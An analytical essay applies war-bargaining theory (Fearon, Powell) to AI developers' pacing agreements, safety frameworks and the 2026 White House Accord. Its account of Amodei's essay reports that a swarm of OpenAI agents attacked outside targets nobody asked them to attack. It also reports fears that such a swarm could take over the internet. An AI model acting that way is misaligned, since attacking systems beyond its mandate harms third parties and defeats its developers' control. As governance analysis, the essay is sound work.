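# Commitment problems and how rivalries end, applied to agreements among AI developers

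## Why rivals fail to make deals that would help them both

A commitment problem arises when two sides would both gain from a deal, but at least one will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop that side from doing so. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars. The same problem may affect frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI without necessarily stopping it. The heads of several other American developers soon voiced support. But a company that slows down may lose the lead to one that doesn't. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, identify the fear of this as an obstacle to pacing, and ask when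 profit-seeking companies could overcome it without government intervention.

A rivalry is a lasting competition between parties that each see the other as a main threat to what they want. In the study of international relations, anarchy means that the parties have no common enforcer, an authority that could punish whoever breaks an agreement. Anarchy in this sense doesn't mean chaos, and either anarchy or rivalry can exist without the other. Two supermarkets in one town are rivals under a common enforcer, while Norway and Sweden have no common enforcer and are hardly rivals.

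### A deal should exist

The political scientist James Fearon wrote in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that the central puzzle about war is that wars are costly but keep happening. Whatever the result of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that result beforehand and skip the fighting. Each side may have expected to gain more than it lost, but that doesn't explain why they fought, because a deal could have given both of them even more.

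Suppose sides A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A will prefer any peaceful split that gives it more than 50, and B will prefer any that leaves it more than 30, which means that A gets less than 70. So every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width, 20, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

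Fearon writes the prize as 1, A's chance of winning as *p*, and the two sides' costs of fighting as *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting then runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. He measures costs relative to the stakes, so two sides with little to win from each other effectively have high costs and a wide range. If A grows stronger, the range shifts in its favor but doesn't close. With a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, for example, it would run from 70 to 90 at *p* = 0.8. Power therefore determines who gets more of the prize, but doesn't by itself explain why the two sides fight.

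The result assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the sides disagree about it, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be split in any proportion. Fearon thought none of these assumptions especially demanding. He also thought that anarchy, the usual explanation for war, fell short as scholars normally stated it. Anarchy means that nothing stops states from fighting, but it doesn't explain why they would pass up a deal they both prefer.

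### What gets in the way

One reason is that a side may have private information about its own strength or resolve, which it has reason to misrepresent. Suppose A still puts its own chances of winning at 0.6, but B knows something about its army that A doesn't and puts its own chances at 0.7. B now values war at 60 and A values it at 50, so no split of 100 can satisfy both.

Both rivals would gain by pooling what they know, but each also wants a better share of the deal. In 1904, on Fearon's account, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had much the better intelligence service and knew how far its own army had improved. Announcing this would not have helped, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A statement is weak evidence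 when a weaker side would say the same thing. A costly signal is stronger evidence of a party's intentions, because it is an act whose losses or risks a party with worse intentions would not accept. In a crisis, that can mean mobilizing troops, which itself makes war more likely.

A commitment problem can arise even when neither side is hiding anything. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace. Knowing they will meet again tomorrow doesn't help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly today will be dead and unable to retaliate.

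The same thing happens to A and B once striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. To keep the peace, A now needs at least 75 − 10 = 65. B wins with probability 0.55 when it strikes first, so it needs at least 45, which leaves A at most 55. No split can satisfy both. Both sides would still prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to a war in which they attack at once, but under every such split at least one of them would gain by attacking first. Fearon doubted that this extreme case had caused many wars, since even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of striking first, they did not reason this way. He thought it more plausible that such advantages shrink the range of splits both sides would accept and make every other obstacle to a deal worse.

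A shift in power can prevent a deal, as a first-strike advantage can, because the side that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to ask for no more later than it asks today. The same problem can arise when winning part of what is in dispute would make a side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns did not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more, and war followed.

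Fearon's remaining explanation is that some stakes can't be split, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He found it the least convincing, because in principle the parties can add side payments, take turns or draw lots. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that indivisible stakes are not a separate explanation. If the throne is worth 100, a lottery that gives A a 60 percent chance of it is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. War is worth only 50 to A and 30 to B, so a bargaining range exists even though the throne can't be split. The obstacle is that neither side can be sure the other will accept the result if it loses the draw.

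Fighting affects the two remaining explanations, private information and commitment problems, very differently. Battles show who is strong and who is willing to suffer. Powell cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that after a few years fighters on both sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. A commitment problem explains such long wars better than ignorance does, since knowing an enemy perfectly doesn't make its promises binding. Learning more about an enemy can even bring on a war. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which grew steadily more confident that Hitler would not settle for anything it was willing to concede.

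### From war to an AI race

In an AI race the prize is a lead in capability, along with the profits and market position it brings a company or the military and political weight it brings a government. "Fighting" means racing, or developing more capable AI as fast as possible. Racing is expensive and displaces safety work. It also exposes all parties to a risk of catastrophe, for instance if developers lose control of a system they have built. The bargaining range is the set of pacing deals that every party prefers to racing. Within that range, the parties can still disagree about many of the terms, including how large a lead the front-runner keeps and how much computing power each side may use.

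*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about devices in AI chips that could help states keep agreements, values cooperation at 1 for each side, a catastrophe at 0 for both, and winning the race at perhaps 2. Suppose also that losing is worth 0. If the side that breaks the deal has only an even chance of winning, because its rival notices at once and responds, then racing is worth 1 minus the probability of catastrophe, and any risk at all makes the deal better. But suppose the first side to break the deal can build a lead unseen and wins nine times in ten. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, breaking the deal is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62, which is more than the 1 from cooperating. Each side then has reason to cheat on an agreement that both prefer to an even race.

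Like the Finnish islands, AI capability is both something rivals compete for and a source of strength in later bargaining. The comparison becomes closer as developers rely more on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build more capable ones.

How hard these problems are to solve depends on who the parties are. American developers do not operate under anarchy, because a legislature can turn their promises into law and a court can enforce contracts between them. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In Fearon's terms, they were asking for the beginnings of an authority that could enforce agreements.

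The United States and China have no higher authority to enforce a deal between them. The deal must either be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, or have an outsider able and willing to punish cheating. Rivalry between countries and rivalry between companies also affect each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American policymakers, as well as the companies, feared that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. A government with that fear may decline to enforce a slowdown among its own companies, even if it could easily do so.

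### Where the comparison is weak

Models of war fit AI racing only loosely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which adapts signaling games by Fearon and Powell to a contest for powerful AI, acknowledges that those games leave out some characteristic features of that contest.

The most important difference, I think it fair to say on Fudenberg and Koh's evidence, is that war only destroys while racing also produces. 

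In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies each choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Until it happens, both companies' profits grow faster if both race. Fearon's bargaining range exists whenever fighting causes any loss, but a pacing deal between equals has to meet a stricter condition. Both companies prefer pacing to racing only if the effective risk of disaster exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the profit growth they give up by slowing down. Here α is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β is the rate at which its rival's capability reduces that profit, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the threshold is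 0.5. If the risk is below the threshold, the companies have no commitment problem to solve, because they would both rather race.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own lost profits as the harm from a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also took losses to society into account. Fearon deliberately set aside wars in which leaders gain while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. That omission matters a good deal for AI, because two developers could both be content with a race that endangers everyone else.

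Shared danger can also encourage restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing toward superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant domains. In the model, losing control of the AI hurts the winner as much as the loser. If the states fear this enough, each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both prefer a joint pause and neither wants to cheat, but each worries about pausing alone.

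That last case is a problem of trust, which is easier to solve than the gunslingers' problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains that a commitment mechanism changes the payoffs, whereas verification leaves them unchanged and lets each side check that the other is doing what it agreed to do. If neither side wants to cheat first, verification may be enough. Fearon thought it farfetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were really their only problem. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing and racing are both stable outcomes when risk is moderate, and a company can't escape the race by slowing down alone. In one of their examples, a leader that slows for a while against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Slowing down would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough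 to keep it racing.

Companies also have options that armies lack. Two developers can merge, which leaves no promise between them to break. The leader can also pay a laggard to stay out of the race, but the draft paper *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows why this fails without an enforcer. A laggard that takes a lump sum can keep racing. If the leader pays in installments, it will stop once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, so a laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Two companies in one country can solve this problem with an enforceable contract, but two governments cannot. A promise to share the winnings also needs an enforcer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, because the winner takes everything, and that promising to share enough of the prize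 removes the incentive.

Winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across the board, may be worth less to governments than it appears. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argued that reaching AGI first would not let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival or shield itself from retaliation. If so, the loser of the race would survive and could respond to a betrayal. Leaders act on what they believe, however, and in the same volume Karl Mueller points out that companies have strong incentives to oversell the technology to attract investment. Companies also have no nuclear deterrent. One that falls too far behind may lose its investors and close, which would leave it unable to retaliate. This problem may therefore apply more to companies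 than to great powers, even though companies, unlike states, have a government that could enforce their agreements.

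## What AI developers have promised, and how earlier promises fared

Frontier AI developers have made public promises of restraint since at least 2018. How far a rival can rely on such a promise depends on what it limits, who checks that the developer keeps it, what happens if the developer breaks it, and whether it still holds if other developers race ahead. The promises that would slow a developer most have tended to let it either decide for itself when they apply or drop them if rivals don't accept the same limits.

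### From OpenAI's charter to company safety frameworks

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. Its leaders feared that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. They promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. They would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

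This promise is probably a bigger concession than any developer has offered since, because it would end the race between two companies instead of slowing it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and whether it has the right values. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race and beating OpenAI at its own game, and OpenAI was still competing with it. That isn't a clear breach, since OpenAI can always answer that no rival has met the conditions. For the same reason, a rival can't base its plans on the promise.

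At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The wording doesn't make this promise conditional on what rivals do. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and the signatories didn't agree on any penalty for breaking the commitments.

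Some developers already had frameworks that committed them to pausing under certain conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders collected the strongest wording in an August 2026 letter to the heads of three companies, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta promised to "stop development" of any model whose critical risks it couldn't mitigate, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of models with critical capabilities until it had strong safeguards.

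The same companies also wrote exceptions into their policies. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its own adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

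In February 2026 Anthropic went further and gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Its new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It would now consider a delay mainly if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

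Each of these exceptions is reasonable by itself. If a rival has already released a dangerous system, a developer that holds back a similar one protects fewer people and gives up just as much. But if Google DeepMind's restraint depends on OpenAI's and vice versa, both promises hold only while each company expects the other to keep its word, and one breach can release every developer with such an exception. The exceptions can also discourage breaches, because a company that knows its own breach will free its rivals has a reason to keep its promise. This works only if rivals can detect a breach and agree on what counts as one, and the frameworks leave both to each company's judgment.

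In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had reached the critical threshold, which tested the company's promise to halt. According to thezvi, OpenAI locked the model down, took extra precautions and deliberately slowed development, but it had no interest in an extended pause, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still meant to release Astra soon. Sanders argued that AI had reached the critical threshold and that the companies should therefore stop. But OpenAI had promised to halt only until its safeguards were strong enough, and OpenAI decides when they are. The framework changed the company's behavior, but much less than the phrase "halt further development" might have led readers to expect.

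Companies that break such promises have mostly faced criticism. Since January 2026, California has also been able to fine a large developer for failing to follow its published framework, though the developer can still rewrite the framework.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal by employees of leading developers, contains no promise by any company. As thezvi explains, the signers wanted the ability to slow AI development later, not an immediate pause. One of them, the policy writer Dean Ball, envisioned a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who was far more alarmed, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, while warning that the number changed from day to day. Thomas wanted to spend the extra time on understanding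 how models work inside and building up independent auditors.

Signers with such different fears could agree because they were asking only for an option, which left the hard questions open. One commentator who liked the idea of pacing admitted having no idea how to measure a speed limit. Others thought the letter too timid. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the situation had become so dangerous that a developer should stop capabilities research even if its rivals did not, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for the rest to stop. This is the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where each side fears losing control enough to pause alone. thezvi did not think things had reached that point, but was less sure than two weeks earlier.

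On September 12, a chief executive also called for developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for having become convinced that this was necessary. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are good enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails.

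Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These are independent assessors, such as the nonprofit METR, who verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes this difficult.
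3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed immediately and unconditionally to the first step, admitting evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a company can admit evaluators and still develop at full speed. The second step limits speed, and Anthropic did not promise to take it alone. Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, since slowing more would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead.

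The other big developers responded the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within an hour Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought "the details need working through". Of the three, only Altman soon made a concrete promise, that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. According to ABC News, he added that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

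*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had already been working with Google and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. He compared this to airlines and aircraft makers, which compete but have worked together on safety for decades, and he announced no limit on development. The comparison suggests sharing knowledge about accidents and safeguards. That is valuable, and much easier to sustain than an agreement on speed, because a company can share a safety technique without giving up its place in the race.

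*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model and wait before using new models for research. OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to AI capability.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for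 the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is two pages long, and signatures fill one of them.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems.
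2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them either way.

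None of the four layers restricts how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could comply in full and still race, as long as it monitored its models carefully. The accord isn't a pacing agreement, but it could support one, because outsiders who already audit a company's safety controls could later audit its compliance with a speed limit.

The arrangements for checking compliance are also weaker than they look. The accord names no auditors and has no legal force (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this sort of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but the worry is sound, because an auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. The auditors' reports also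 go to each company's own board, so Google would not learn from them whether OpenAI was keeping its word.

The accord creates no penalty for a breach and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

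This was the government's second voluntary arrangement of the year. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, Trump had set up a framework under which developers could submit certain frontier models for review before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the order as a return to an idea Trump had rejected. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, he had revoked President Biden's order, which placed requirements on developers. A developer that accepts limits because the government backs them has to consider that this president or the next may remove them.

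### The promises compared

| Promise | What it limits | Who checks | What a breach costs | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI | OpenAI | Criticism | Yes, on their values and progress |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Models whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds | Mainly the company | Criticism | No |
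| Company safety frameworks (from 2023) | Dangerous models that lack adequate safeguards | Mainly the company | Criticism, and fines in California since 2026 | Increasingly |
| Employees' letter (July 2026) | Nothing yet; it asks for the means to slow down later | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (September 2026) | Secrecy, but not speed | Independent evaluators | Criticism | Anthropic's does not |
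| Amodei's second step, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed in general terms | The rate of AI progress | Embedded evaluators, where companies admit them | Not yet settled | Yes, and on governments |
| Safety cooperation among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (2026) | No limit announced | Nobody announced | Possibly the end of the cooperation | Yes |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Unmonitored development, but not speed | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | No penalty | No |

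The Seoul commitments come closest to an unconditional limit, but that limit quickly became conditional in the companies' own frameworks. In 2026 the developers mostly improved how commitments are checked. Embedded evaluators are a real advance on companies evaluating themselves, but as of early December they had no agreed speed limit to check.

### Cheap talk, self-interest and audiences

The simplest objection to the September endorsements is that a company that intended to race could have posted the same sentences, so by Fearon's reasoning rivals should learn little from them. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law made them. Otherwise, Sacks would treat their statements as "just another bid for regulatory capture", which means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Berkowitz also saw a defensive motive. With elections 51 days away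 and legislators under pressure to act, publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms.

Karpf argues that Anthropic shouldn't be the one to decide how the industry slows down, even if Amodei's concern is sincere. The company, Karpf says, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company may well gain from a slowdown that keeps every competitor in its current position.

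If pacing really does suit Anthropic, though, Anthropic is more likely to keep its promise, at least until it loses its lead. Self-interest therefore gives a rival more reason to trust the promise, whereas a rival would have less reason to trust it if it were cheap talk. Karpf's argument supports having someone else write the rules, but it gives little reason to expect Anthropic to break them while it is ahead.

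Some of the developers' actions did involve a sacrifice. Altman announced in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That looks like only a modest costly signal because, as Basu notes, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. On the day of the White House signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's training delay in November partly met Sacks's dare, because a company intent on racing as fast as possible would not have chosen it.

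The best defense of public promises is that they create an audience. In a 1994 article, Fearon argued that leaders who make a public threat and then back down are punished at home, which makes their threats more believable abroad. A developer that breaks a promise might likewise be punished by its employees, customers or legislators. Amodei describes how this works in recruitment. Anthropic asks people who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Amodei is a chief executive vouching for his own strategy, but Altman did match the promise of embedded evaluators within days, and the White House Accord asked all six signatories to accept outside assessment.

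Others can also use a promise after a company is no longer willing to keep it. Six months after Anthropic withdrew its 2023 pledge to pause, Senator Sanders demanded that the company keep it. A legislature might one day write the pledge's wording into law.

But Anthropic's retreat also shows that an audience may do little to punish a company for dropping a promise. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026 and, by Karpf's account, was winning the race in September. Recruits and customers can reward practices they can see, such as giving evaluators a desk, but they can't see how fast a company's unreleased models are improving. Investors are also an audience, and they may prefer that the company doesn't slow down.

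## How shifting power makes a promise worthless

A sincere promise can still be useless to a rival if the side making it is about to become much stronger. Suppose two developers agree to limit their speed, and one of them expects a breakthrough next year. It can promise not to use the breakthrough to demand better terms, but it will have little reason to keep that promise afterward, and its rival can foresee this. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that a declining state may respond to this problem with a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later.

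### Fight now or wait

Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be before this happens. In his model, two sides divide a prize each period, as two states might divide the revenue from a province. Either side can go to war at any time, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on, minus whatever the war destroys. Neither side will therefore accept a deal worth less than what it could expect from fighting.

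Suppose side 2 is strong today but side 1 will be stronger tomorrow. Side 2 can fight now, while its chances are good, or accept a deal. Side 1 can offer the entire prize for the current period, but from the next period on it will be strong and will never settle for less than it could then win by fighting. The most it can credibly offer is therefore all of today's prize plus whatever is left of later prizes after it takes that minimum. If side 2 can get more than that by fighting today, it fights, even though both sides know exactly how much the war will destroy.

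Powell writes *B* for the value of the whole stream of prizes, *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) and *M*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) for what each side can secure by fighting at time *t*, and δ for the discount factor, the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period. The two sides fail to reach a deal if

δ*M*<sub>1</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)].

The left-hand side of the inequality is the amount by which side 1's minimum is about to grow. The right-hand side is the surplus from peace, the part of the prize that neither side could secure by fighting. When the growth exceeds the surplus, side 1 cannot credibly compensate side 2 for waiting.

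If both sides are very patient and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the condition for war becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war. If war destroys half, the increase would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because the more the racers themselves stand to lose from a race, the larger the shift in power that a pacing agreement can survive.

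### A worked example

The numbers in this example don't describe any actual rivalry. The prize is worth 1 in each period and the discount factor is 0.9. The winner of a war gets the whole prize from then on, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a period. All values are per-period averages, with a weight of 0.1 on the current period and 0.9 on all later periods together.

The declining side would win a war today with probability 0.7, so war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to it. In the next period its chance of winning will fall to 0.3. The rising side will then be able to get 0.6 by fighting, so it will leave its rival at most 0.4. If the declining side waits, it can get at most the whole prize now and 0.4 in every later period, which is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. That is less than 0.6, so it fights. The rising side gets only 0.2 from this war. Both sides would have preferred a deal that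 gave the declining side 70 percent of the prize forever, but the declining side has no reason to believe the rising side would honor it once it could get 0.6 by fighting.

The same fall is less dangerous if it happens gradually.

| How the declining side's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | Most that waiting can be worth | War now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one step | 0.460 | 0.6 | War |
| In two equal steps | 0.514 | 0.6 | War |
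| In three equal steps | 0.563 | 0.6 | War |
| In four equal steps | 0.606 | 0.6 | A deal is possible |
| In eight equal steps | 0.734 | 0.6 | A deal is possible |

With four steps, the rising side can make waiting slightly better than war by handing over the whole prize for four periods before taking its larger share. With eight steps, it does not have to give up as much.

The three-step case shows why looking at one period at a time isn't enough. Each step increases what the rising side can secure by only about 0.1, well below the surplus of 0.2, so no single step meets Powell's condition for war. The declining side fights anyway because it looks ahead to the whole decline. Gradual change is safer than sudden change, but Krainin (2015) found that even relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist.

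It is hard to say how often this has caused real wars. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the argument depends on what leaders expected, and *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that statistical tests therefore need a measure of those expectations, while researchers can usually observe only power itself.

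### Pauses and pacing

Suppose the two sides in the example agree to freeze their relative power for ten periods, after which the declining side's chance drops to 0.3 in one step. They can live in peace until the last period of the freeze, when the declining side faces the same choice as before, between 0.6 from fighting and 0.46 from waiting, and it fights. Krainin likewise found that a shift in power may cause war only after some time has passed, so a period of peace is weak evidence that the rivals have solved their problem.

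A pause in AI development that ends with everyone returning to full speed has the same defect. The pause could even make the later jump larger if developers spend it buying chips and refining methods that they all put to use the day it ends. A pause is still useful if the parties use the time to make the jump smaller or less frightening, for instance by setting up ways to check on each other.

Pacing is more promising because it can turn one large shift in power into several small ones, with time after each to adjust the terms. Only the developers' relative speed matters. If both slow down equally, neither gains on the other, but if the leader slows while the other moves at full speed, the leader's relative power declines and it has a reason to break the agreement before it loses its lead.

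In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps makes a case against going slowly. She argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and that faster development could be safer if it is also more transparent. Her argument is compatible with Powell's model, which leaves out uncertainty. But it means that slow progress in secret could ease the commitment problem while making the problem of private information worse.

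### Striking first, and prizes that bring power

Power can shift without any long-term trend. Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another case of the same mechanism, because a side that bargains today instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to attack first. In the earlier example of sides A and B, no split could keep the peace because the 30-point advantage of striking first was larger than the 20 points the two would lose by fighting.

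Complying with an AI agreement can give a developer's rivals a chance to gain an advantage. If a developer stops a training run on Monday, its rivals can keep going on Tuesday. If the developers slow down in small steps, rivals gain less from each such chance.

Some prizes are themselves sources of power, like the islands that Finland refused to cede. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, proved that a state won't necessarily fight over the first demand for such a prize. If small concessions cause only small changes in power, the two states never fight. The stronger one asks each time for just enough to leave its rival indifferent between conceding and fighting, and over time it may take a great deal without a war.

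This changes if power jumps, for example because one more strip of land includes a mountain pass. The state that would have to give up the pass may then prefer to fight. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump could cause war between sufficiently patient states, because war brought a one-time loss that was trivial to them next to an endless stream of benefits. Powell assumed instead that war permanently destroys a fraction of the prize, and found that the jump has to be fairly large to cause war.

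Much therefore depends on whether AI development has a threshold that suddenly makes whoever crosses it much stronger, as capturing a mountain pass can in a territorial dispute. Customers, revenue and chips all make a developer stronger, but mostly gradually. Recursive self-improvement is the most likely exception, since a developer whose models did nearly all of its research might pull ahead quickly. If such a threshold exists, an agreement needs its strictest limits just below it. Without one, the leader could slowly squeeze out a lagging developer, which would never have a good moment to fight back.

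Fearon's peaceful result also assumes that both states care equally about the future. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, found that bargaining can fail if the rising side is impatient, because it then refuses to give up much today for later gains. Some AI companies are impatient in much this way. A rising developer that has to show investors rapid growth can't easily let a rival take the whole market for a year, however well it expects to do afterwards.

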